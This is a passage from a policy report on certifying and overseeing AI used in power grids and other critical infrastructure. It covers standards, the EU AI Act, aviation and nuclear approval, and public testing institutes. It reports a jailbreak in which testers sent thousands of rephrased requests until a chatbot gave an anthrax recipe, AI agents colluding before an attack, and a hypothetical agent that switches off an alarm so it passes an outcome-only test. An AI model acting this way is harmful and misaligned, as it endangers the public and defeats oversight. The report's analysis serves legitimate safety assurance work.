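The design also changes who can do the assurance work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that in simplex the safety argument depends on the verified safe controller, which does not have to match everything the AI can do. The company's protection engineers already know how to assess relays and breakers. They could also accept a retrained network with less new testing, provided the limits on its commands stay the same and it does not issue many more dangerous commands than the old version. For this kind of narrow component, a protection layer partly makes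 up for the shortage of verification methods.

This protection does less to prevent harm within the permitted limits. A network that stays within every limit may still disconnect twice as many homes as necessary, so the company has to test for that directly.

The control-room assistant benefits least from protection systems, because no simple device can reject a plausible but mistaken explanation of why an alarm is sounding. A protection layer can block some of the dangerous commands that staff might send after reading such an explanation, such as an order to disconnect 2 GW. The company still needs tests of the advice itself and evidence that its staff notice when the advice is wrong.

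## Standards, certification and sector approval

A protection layer lets the company's own engineers assess more of the load-shedding system, but they still need to know what counts as a pass. In older branches of engineering, a technical standard defines this. Committees are still drafting many of the standards for AI in infrastructure, so the certifiers and regulators who depend on them have had to wait.

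### From standard to approval

A technical standard sets out what a product, process or organisation must achieve, and often how to check it. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether it does. The manufacturer, the buyer or an independent certification body may carry it out. An accreditation body checks that the certifiers are competent. In the EU, national authorities can designate a certifier as a notified body, which may carry out legally required assessments. Most products can go on sale after conformity assessment, but in aviation and nuclear power a regulator must also approve the design or its use.

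If the transmission company asks for a certificate for its neural network before anyone has written a standard, one certifier might accept 299 simulated disturbances without a failure. Another might want 2,995 and a comparison with recordings from the real grid. An accreditation body cannot say which certifier is working properly, because it has no agreed requirements to judge them against. The company cannot ask for a "certified" network in a tender and know what it will get. Even if all of these people are competent and willing to work, they have to wait for a committee to write the standard.

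*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in both the standards and the national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment.

### What the ISO and IEC standards certify

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes, is a technical report. It informs engineers but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements on a subject too new for a full international standard. Its three parts, still in draft in 2025, cover requirements, guidance and worked examples.

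An assessor using the older report can conclude that the load-shedding network probably belongs in Class II and needs additional methods. With a specification, the assessor could record which of a list of requirements the developers had met. But no known method can assure a Class III network, so a committee can at most require engineers to put conventional protection around the AI.

Buyers may also see certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation manages its AI. The auditor checks that the supplier has this system and follows it, but does not test the supplier's network on any disturbances. A supplier could therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell a network that fails whenever the two hillside lines go down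 together.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has some value, because a supplier that keeps no record of its training data will struggle to get one. The system for issuing these certificates is also nearly complete, since a 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. Certification is therefore most developed for the organisation that makes the AI, but this form of certification provides the least evidence about whether the AI is safe enough for a grid.

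### Which infrastructure systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its second entry covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The original definition of a safety component did not let suppliers tell whether their product was one, according to the Official Journal of the European Union, and risked covering too much. The amended text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

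- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property;
- its failure or malfunction endangers them.

The amendment excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety.

The load-shedding network probably meets both tests. It exists to prevent a blackout, and a malfunction could cut off a clinic. The second test would cover it even if its supplier called it an optimisation tool on the grounds that it reduces the number of customers who lose power.

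A demand forecast is a harder case. It is usually used to plan generation at low cost, but a bad forecast can leave the grid short of reserves. Whether that endangers anyone depends on the grid's other protections, which a company that sells forecasting software may know little about.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems. According to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, a lawyers' commentary on Mondaq, software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component whatever its maker calls it, because a fault could cause a fire or explosion or release carbon monoxide. That example comes from the rules for AI inside regulated products. For the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the Commission looks mainly at the provider's stated purpose, which gives the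 provider some influence over the classification.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the guidelines, having a person in the loop does not take a system out of the high-risk category, so the company's advice stage could count as well as its automatic stage. The Commission also treats linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so a supplier cannot avoid the category by dividing a product into parts that each look harmless. The guidelines are drafts and predate the final wording of the amendment.

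Some systems that can disrupt a plant may still fall outside these duties. According to a recital of the original Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. An agent that disconnects part of a control network during an attack might therefore be exempt, even though its mistakes could stop a pump.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date of the exclusion for optimisation and convenience, eight months after the infrastructure duties begin. Until then, suppliers will have to work from the definition and its recital.

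### The provider checks its own work

Under the Act, the supplier of the protection equipment is the "provider" and has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and give the operator usable instructions. It must design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The operator, called the "deployer", must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

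None of this sets a maximum probability of failure on demand or a minimum number of tests. The supplier has to decide what accuracy is appropriate for shedding load and declare it. The oversight duty is also hard to apply to a network that acts too fast for staff to stop a wrong command.

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of an AI product for critical infrastructure assesses conformity itself, without a notified body, through a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management system, compares its documentation with the legal requirements and confirms that it developed the product as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. If the supplier later modifies the product substantially, it has to repeat this self-assessment.

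With internal control, suppliers don't have to wait for notified bodies that may not yet exist, but the person who decides that 299 simulated disturbances are enough works for the supplier. In this respect the AI Act is weaker than IEC 61508, which expects an assessor with some independence. The company buying the system should therefore not accept the CE mark in place of a functional safety assessment, and can require an independent assessor in its contract.

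Under internal control, a supplier can still sign the declaration when a standard is missing, because it can argue directly from the words of the Act. But neither the supplier nor the authority that later inspects the file has an agreed way to show whether that argument is good enough.

The Act does more to address the shortage of information. If the supplier builds its product on another company's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to meet its duties. This right belongs to the supplier, so it doesn't give the transmission company direct access to the training records.

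An operator can also become a provider, as the transmission company would if it put a general-purpose assistant to a high-risk use that the seller had not intended. The seller would then have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But according to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, this duty does not apply if the seller has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A seller could probably meet that condition with a sentence in its terms of use.

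### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The infrastructure duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

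The sixteen-month delay also affects which systems the rules will cover. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the deadline. A supplier that installs its network in November 2027 therefore has fewer duties than one that installs the same network in January 2028. If retraining does not count as a significant design change, an operator could run a network for years, through many updates, without the supplier having to assess it under the Act.

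The relevant standards are harmonised standards. The European Commission requests them, and JTC 21, a committee run by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes them. After checking them against the law, the Commission cites them in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's request, a provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

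EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to complete the process. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. The standard gives suppliers a clearer way to meet the Act's Article 17, on how a provider organises its work, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". However, it applies to every sector alike and does not specify how to show that a grid will survive a disturbance.

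The standards closer to that problem are less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft open for comment in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard reached the same stage on 7 May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its planned publication date as January 2027. After publication, each standard must still pass the Commission's review before it provides any presumption of conformity.

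To save time, CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. National members normally comment on a draft in an "enquiry" and later hold a formal vote on the final text. Under the measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that members receive well in the enquiry can be published without the formal vote. The committee then addresses their comments in the next edition. Suppliers get a usable standard sooner, but it may contain mistakes that reviewers have already found.

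The measure seems to have worked for EN 18286, which appeared about six months before the planned publication date of 31 January 2027 listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. The law firm CMS reports that a small group was also to finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members objected, warning of weaker consensus and serious unintended consequences.

The drafting process has also drawn outside criticism. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An organisation whose complaint led to one inquiry had asked which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC, and how varied the experts on JTC 21 are. Both issues affect infrastructure; for example, a committee with few power or water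 engineers may write a standard that suits recruitment software better than a relay.

### Aviation

Aircraft and railways come mainly under their own safety laws, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly. Under the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. A manufacturer still needs the aviation regulator's approval before its product can fly.

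Europe's aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sorts AI by how work is divided between the system and a person.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Nearest equivalent in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports what a person perceives or works out | Highlights unusual readings |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide and choose an action | Recommends which customers to disconnect |
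| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks under a person's direction | Disconnects a block after staff approve the plan |
| 2B | Works jointly with a person towards a shared goal | Revises the plan with staff as the disturbance develops |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Sheds load slowly enough for staff to intervene |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Sheds load within seconds |

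EASA's concept paper of March 2024 gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. The company's advice stage resembles Level 1B, but its automatic stage resembles Level 3B, which the paper does not cover. If grid regulators copied the aviation scheme, the company would have a route to approval only for the advice stage.

The guidance centers on learning assurance. Conventional aircraft software relies on development assurance, which requires tracing requirements to code, and a trained network breaks that trace. EASA therefore wants planned evidence that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well on data it has not seen.

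Under EASA's process, developers first define the conditions in which the model will operate, then show that their data cover those conditions. They train the model and verify it, then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion may change its outputs. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA's version adds a second descent and climb for the learning, so it looks like a W.

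The aviation approach has much in common with AMLAS, and also leaves the team to argue how much data and testing is enough. But an aviation team has to convince a regulator that can refuse approval, while under the AI Act an infrastructure supplier assesses its own argument.

EASA released its first formal proposal for AI rules for comment in November 2025. The industry is drafting its own standard, which would give manufacturers a recognised way to show compliance. EUROCAE in Europe calls it ED-324, and SAE International in the United States calls it ARP6983. Their joint working group began in 2019 and was still drafting in 2025. It limited the first edition to models that finish training before they enter service, the same restriction the load-shedding network would face under ISO/IEC TR 5469.

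### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out shared principles but does not create a new form of approval. The regulators say developers should start from existing nuclear safety principles, consider how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be, and design the surrounding plant to limit the consequences of failure. They also want evidence about the people who will work with the AI and a plan for managing the model as it changes.

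Under this approach, a tool that sorts maintenance reports needs far less evidence than one that can shut down a reactor. The approach also fits the existing nuclear practice of not relying on a single program, however reliable. But each applicant has to work out what the principles require for its own plant. The first applicant to propose a learned component for a safety system will have to pay for much of the argument that later applicants can reuse.

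In 2023 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency reported on a regulatory sandbox in which they discussed proposed uses of AI with the industry before anyone applied for permission. This helps developers learn what regulators will ask, without committing the regulators to an answer.

The best-known deployment since the joint paper is much more modest than reactor control. In November 2024 the Californian utility PG&E announced that its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would use generative AI from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search plant documents. This shows that a nuclear operator will buy such a tool, but it is not evidence that a regulator would accept a learned component in a reactor's protection system.

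### Railways and the grid

The Omnibus may help railways gather evidence on AI systems, though it does not give them a route to approval. Member states may now let companies test AI under real conditions in products covered by rail and aviation law. The state must first notify the Commission of its testing framework, and the company must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. For instance, a train could carry a camera system to detect obstacles while the driver remains in charge. The authority would then have results from real fog and level crossings before deciding whether to approve the system.

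For the load-shedding network, existing grid rules may be a bigger obstacle than any AI standard. The EU's network code on emergencies and restoration requires transmission companies to have an automatic scheme that disconnects demand in steps as the frequency falls, starting at 49 Hz in continental Europe. The code was written for conventional relays, and a network able to vary freely which customers it disconnects, and when, could not simply replace them.

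A company there could instead let the network act before the frequency reaches 49 Hz and keep the mandatory scheme as the fallback, which is close to the simplex design. The company would have to show that the network's early action did not disrupt the later steps, for example by disconnecting customers whom the relays were set to disconnect later.

### NIST's critical-infrastructure profile

The United States has no equivalent of Annex III. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and profiles adapt it to particular uses. The concept note of April 2026 announced a profile for critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) invited people who work on standards to suggest documents that the profile should align with.

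No draft profile seems to have followed the concept note. As of June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still directed readers to the note. NIST was also revising the main framework, so a profile written for the old version may need changes when the new one comes out.

The note indicates what NIST hopes to cover. Sheh and Stanley plan to reconcile the vocabulary of AI and infrastructure engineers, which would help assessors who have to read both. They also want rigorous testing and verification that accounts for old equipment and limited resources. Their examples include systems that predict and maintain stability with "verifiable performance guarantees". Engineers can already provide something like this for a small network with a stated limit on its output, but not for the stability of a whole grid. A profile that required such a guarantee for a grid would describe a research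 goal.

Even a finished profile would guide an operator's choices but not lead to a certificate. It could still be useful in contracts, because a small water company that cannot write its own technical requirements could copy them from the profile. Suppliers would then get used to seeing the same requirements.

The four routes differ most in who can say no.

| Route | Who checks before use | What the applicant has to show | State of the AI rules |
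|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | The provider itself | Its documents and quality system meet the Act | Duties start in December 2027, with key standards unfinished |
| European aviation | EASA | The usual aircraft evidence, plus learning assurance | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2, and a formal proposal from 2025 |
| Nuclear power in Britain, the US and Canada | The national regulator | A safety argument for the particular plant | Joint principles from 2024 |
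| NIST profile | Nobody | Nothing, because it is voluntary | Concept note from April 2026 |

### Drafting times and model releases

Even under the faster procedure, EN 18286 took 349 days to get from the start of its enquiry on 30 October 2025 to citation in the Official Journal. The Commission first requested standards for the Act in 2023, so the whole process took more than three years. A supplier that updates its load-shedding network every six months would have issued at least six versions in that time. General-purpose models change faster. In the three months between the standard's adoption and its citation, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5.

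The comparison makes the problem look worse than it is for some standards. A committee does not need to rewrite a quality management standard for each new model, just as IEC 61508 did not need a new edition for each new processor. A requirement to test on hidden data, or to keep the previous version available, should remain useful through many model releases.

Requirements tied to a particular technique go out of date much sooner. A standard that prescribed a benchmark for control-room assistants could be useless on publication if every current model already had a perfect score. When the aviation working group first met in 2019, hardly anyone was proposing language models for safety-related work. The group chose to begin with models that stop learning before they enter service, which gave it a stable subject but leaves out many of the systems now offered to operators.

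Committees could make a standard last longer by standardising the form of the evidence and updating the test separately. They might require a supplier to report its failure rate under the operator's own conditions, with a stated confidence level, and let a smaller group maintain the list of accepted test methods. Somebody would still have to maintain that list, and the people able to do it are in demand elsewhere.

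### The dispute over slow approval

Slow approval can mean a safeguard is working. If nobody can yet show that a neural network is safe enough to control an aircraft, it should not control one. Waiting also gives other users time to discover faults first, and a bad method can stay in use for years once it is in a standard. The committee members who objected to the faster European procedure made part of this argument.

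The opposing view is that operators who cannot get approval for a well-tested use of AI will turn to uses that nobody checks. A company might abandon a load-shedding neural network because it has no route to a safety integrity level (SIL), then buy a language model sold as an assistant for control-room staff. The assistant might have none of the output limits, protection layer or thousands of simulated tests that the network would have had. If staff follow its advice during a disturbance, the company is using AI in a safety decision with much less evidence than it would have needed for the network.

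Which view is right depends largely on whether systems can be used during the delay. In aviation and nuclear power, a system without approval stays out of service. Delay therefore avoids the system's risks, but it also allows any accidents that a better system would have prevented. Under the AI Act, however, nobody outside the supplier has to approve a product for critical infrastructure in advance. When the standards were late, lawmakers postponed the duties and left the products on sale. Other safety laws and the grid's own rules still apply, but the delay to the AI Act does not itself protect anyone from a faulty AI system.

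There is little evidence on how often approval rules push operators towards unchecked uses of AI. Verdantix found that utilities use AI widely for forecasting and planning but little for autonomous control. This could mean that the rules have kept AI away from dangerous work, or that they have moved it into advice that affects the same work. The adoption surveys do not settle this, because none measured how much staff rely on AI advice when making safety decisions.

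The second danger is not a reason to approve automatic control faster. An operator can reduce the danger by listing each advisory tool, recording which decisions staff base on it, and running drills in which the tool gives wrong advice. This takes staff time but no new science, and the operator can start before the standards are ready.

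## Regulators and public testing institutes

Suppose the transmission company tells its regulator that its control-room assistant gives harmful advice in fewer than 1% of disturbances. To check this, the regulator needs specialists who can judge whether the company's tests support the figure, and somewhere to repeat some of those tests. It also needs access to the model and its records, and the legal power to order changes if the claim is wrong.

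The US agency responsible for car safety crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. An AI model is harder to check in this way. Its developer may replace it within months, whereas a car stays the same after the agency has tested one like it. A regulator that pays for ordinary access can ask the model questions but cannot see how the developer trained it.

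### Regulators that know the plant

The British government wants existing regulators to handle most AI at the point of use. In *AI Security Institute*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) described these expert regulators as best placed to do so. In a later answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said the government had committed to work with regulators to boost their capabilities.

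This policy has an advantage in infrastructure because regulators already have legal power over the companies that run the plant, whatever technology those companies use.

| Regulator | What it can do about an unsafe system |
|---|---|
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain | Set conditions on a site's licence, refuse permission for a change, stop work |
| Ofgem, for gas and electricity in Britain | Set licence conditions, order a company to comply, fine it |
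| Civil Aviation Authority, UK | Refuse to certify an aircraft or approve an operator |
| Office of Rail and Road, Britain | Ban the use of dangerous equipment, prosecute |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), US | Refuse a reactor licence or a change to one, order a shutdown |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), US | Make NERC's reliability standards mandatory, fine companies that break them |
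| CISA, US | Mostly advise |

Nuclear and aviation regulators can keep a system out of service until the evidence satisfies them. Energy regulators such as Ofgem in Britain and FERC in the United States mainly set rules for companies and enforce them. They could penalise a transmission company after a blackout, but they would not normally examine a neural network before the company started using it.

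These regulators also employ people who understand the equipment, and some have tested how operators work with it. The NRC's control-room experiments are close to the tests an assessor of an AI assistant would need, and ONR's sandbox gave its inspectors early practice with proposed uses of AI.

The main weakness of regulators and public testing institutes is their limited access to models. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can demand documents from a nuclear operator, but the operator may not have its supplier's training records. ONR could then refuse permission, which would protect the public but would not produce the missing evidence. Asking the developer directly may not work either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most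 of the advanced models.

GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*, an opinion article about finance, criticises the reliance on existing regulators. In March 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, warned that AI agents might secretly collude. OpenAI's agents did something similar before they attacked Hugging Face in July, but the regulators' remit did not let them do much about the danger. The forum's members cover competition, finance, data protection and communications, but not power, water, rail or nuclear plants.

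CISA has knowledge of AI but little regulatory power. It helped write the 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology and the October 2026 incident practices, but operators are not required to follow either. It also lost a large part of its staff in 2025, which leaves fewer people to help operators apply the advice.

### Institutes that know the models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, tests the most advanced general-purpose models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 *New York Times* report in *The Indian Express*, describes four AISI experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When the chatbot refused, they used a program to send it thousands of variations of the request until it gave them a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.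 AISI tells developers what it finds, and they try to fix the problems.

AISI had roughly 100 employees at the time. According to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, it has an annual budget of about £66 million and received £240 million from the government in 2025. AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the government announced another £120 million in October.

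AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as CAISI, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP puts this at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan in CAISSI's total. It also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff, which implies that CAISSI has no more than about 33 people.

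Low pay makes it hard for both to recruit. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that people able to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty" in public service before they return to industry. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than companies offer. Transformer reports that CAISI, though small, has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

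The US centre has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The centre's staff apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos shortly before the government blocked foreign access to the model, but their results seem to have had little influence on that decision.

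Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of vulnerabilities that AISI found in recent models, but none found by the American centre, CAISI. This is limited evidence that CAISI finds fewer vulnerabilities, because developers decide what to publish and the government may keep some of CAISI's findings secret. However, a water company choosing a model can't use findings that are kept secret.

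In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. AP later said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Infrastructure operators would benefit from the extra money only if the centre resumed publishing.

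Neither AISI nor CAISI can force a developer to hand over a model. The US framework invites companies to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes it as voluntary. The administration has other ways to apply pressure. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, later lifted them, and asked OpenAI to limit a release.

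The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and fine the developer. These powers took effect only in August 2026. They would help the office investigate the model inside the transmission company's assistant, but it would still need a grid engineer to judge the assistant's advice.

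AISI told the prime minister in a November 2026 letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). A research institute has an interest in calling for more research, but the best-funded testing body in the world would have little reason to understate what it can do. Its warning suggests that hiring more testers would close only part of the gap.

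### The 17-day interruption

Until autumn 2026, AISI's voluntary arrangements worked well. In April, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1.

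On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cites Politico, the request came from the National Cyber Director's office. Cairncross, who runs that office, is one of the two officials the CAISSI staff were to report to.

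A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a few weeks earlier. Both can be true if American testers had already finished testing Astra.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that AISI would regain early access. Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed in a speech that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual break may have been longer or shorter. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to models other than Mythos 5.1.

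NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan lobbied for the change. When asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The immediate loss to the transmission company was probably small, because AISI would not have tested whether these models understood the company's alarms. The longer-term risk is greater. If British regulators came to rely on AISI for evidence about models, the US government could cut off that evidence just as suppliers were adding a new model to their products. A British law requiring access would not fully solve this, because Britain could ban a model whose developer refused to share it but could not easily make an American company disobey the US government.

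### Work that brings the two together

Suppose the transmission company's assistant sometimes recommends reconnecting a line before staff have checked the voltage at both ends. A grid inspector would see that this is dangerous, but might not know whether it was a rare error or something the model does whenever staff phrase a question in a certain way. A model tester could find out by running the question a thousand times in different wordings, but might not notice that the advice was wrong.

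The inspector, the company's engineers and the testers would have to test the assistant together. The inspector and engineers could choose the disturbances and decide which answers would cause harm. The testers could supply the software, vary the questions and check whether the model behaved differently when it detected a test. For an agent, they would also need to examine every action it took. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by AP, warns that a test that checks only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. An agent might turn off an alarm to restore the grid's frequency, and it would still pass a test that checked only the frequency.

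Most of the joint work so far concerns cybersecurity. Gold describes Gold Eagle, a White House clearinghouse in which AI companies, security firms, utilities and banks coordinate the repair of software flaws that AI has found. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together. Industry and government engineers confirm that a flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and work on a fix. This takes knowledge of both the software and the plant, because a flaw in a pump controller may be urgent at one plant and harmless at another where attackers cannot reach the controller. Gold Eagle looks for faults in software that operators already use, but it does not test whether an AI system they want to buy would do its job safely.

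NIST has also set up two research centres with MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* reports that one of them will help water, electricity and internet providers withstand AI-enabled threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this centre will develop AI tools for security staff and test them in pilots. NIST (2026) has since announced that it will use the centres for two of its projects in the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation.

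The pilots could produce useful evidence if NIST publishes the failures as well as the successes. But the centres' stated purpose is to "drive the development and adoption" of AI tools, including agents. Their combined $20 million is twice what CAISSI receives from Congress in a year, so by this measure the government is spending more on getting these two industries to adopt AI tools than on its main body for testing AI models.

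British efforts also emphasise cybersecurity. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the October budget package included AI tools for finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity is a natural place for these bodies to start, because a model tester can recognise a software flaw without knowing how a grid works. Testing a model's advice about load shedding requires much closer cooperation with the electricity sector.

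### Shared test facilities

A regulator does not need its own laboratory if it can use another organisation's. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data it withholds from their developers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, organisations with suitable data can submit a set of tasks and learn how leading models perform on it. Developers can submit a model and see how it compares with others across all the tasks.

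NIST's programme addresses an important weakness of public benchmarks: a model may have seen the answers during training. The programme starts with models that handle both text and images, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add more, and the published outline doesn't prevent a grid regulator from proposing one. If a regulator submitted 300 grid disturbances with agreed answers, small companies could see how the main models performed without paying for separate tests.

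The results would help a company choose a model, but the company would learn little from them about the finished product, which also includes the supplier's instructions, tools and safety checks. A set of 300 disturbances from one region would not match another region's operational profile. Utilities may also hesitate to send NIST detailed records of how their grids fail, because an attacker could use them.

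AISI offers a different kind of shared facility, an open-source evaluation tool called Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers already use it. A sector regulator could run its own tasks in Inspect on its own computers, and would have to send grid data elsewhere only if the model ran elsewhere. It would still have to employ someone who could write good tasks and interpret the results.

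The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, has a Centre for AI Measurement. The laboratory could check whether two test teams get the same result for the same system and, if they don't, find out why. It could also help the transmission company estimate the error in its simulator.

### One central regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examines gaps in British law across all uses of AI. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that the committee wants a statutory body that could test systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones, but they object that a single regulator might not understand how AI works in each industry. Supporters can reply that the same language model may be used in a hospital, a bank and a control room, so it makes little sense for three regulators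 to ask its developer the same questions.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends a regulator for advanced models, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or tests, block releases and suspend services. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI would supply technical evidence.

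Suspending a service could endanger infrastructure. If twenty utilities used assistants built on the same model, suspending it during a storm could leave all twenty without their assistants. The regulator would need to know who depended on the model and whether staff could work without it, which is another reason for the map of AI use that techUK has requested. It would also need to agree with the energy regulator on who decides in an emergency.

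ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into a regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that this would threaten AISI's position as a trusted technical body. The worry is reasonable while access is voluntary, because a developer has less reason to share a model if the findings could lead to a ban. It is weaker if the law requires the developer to share the model.

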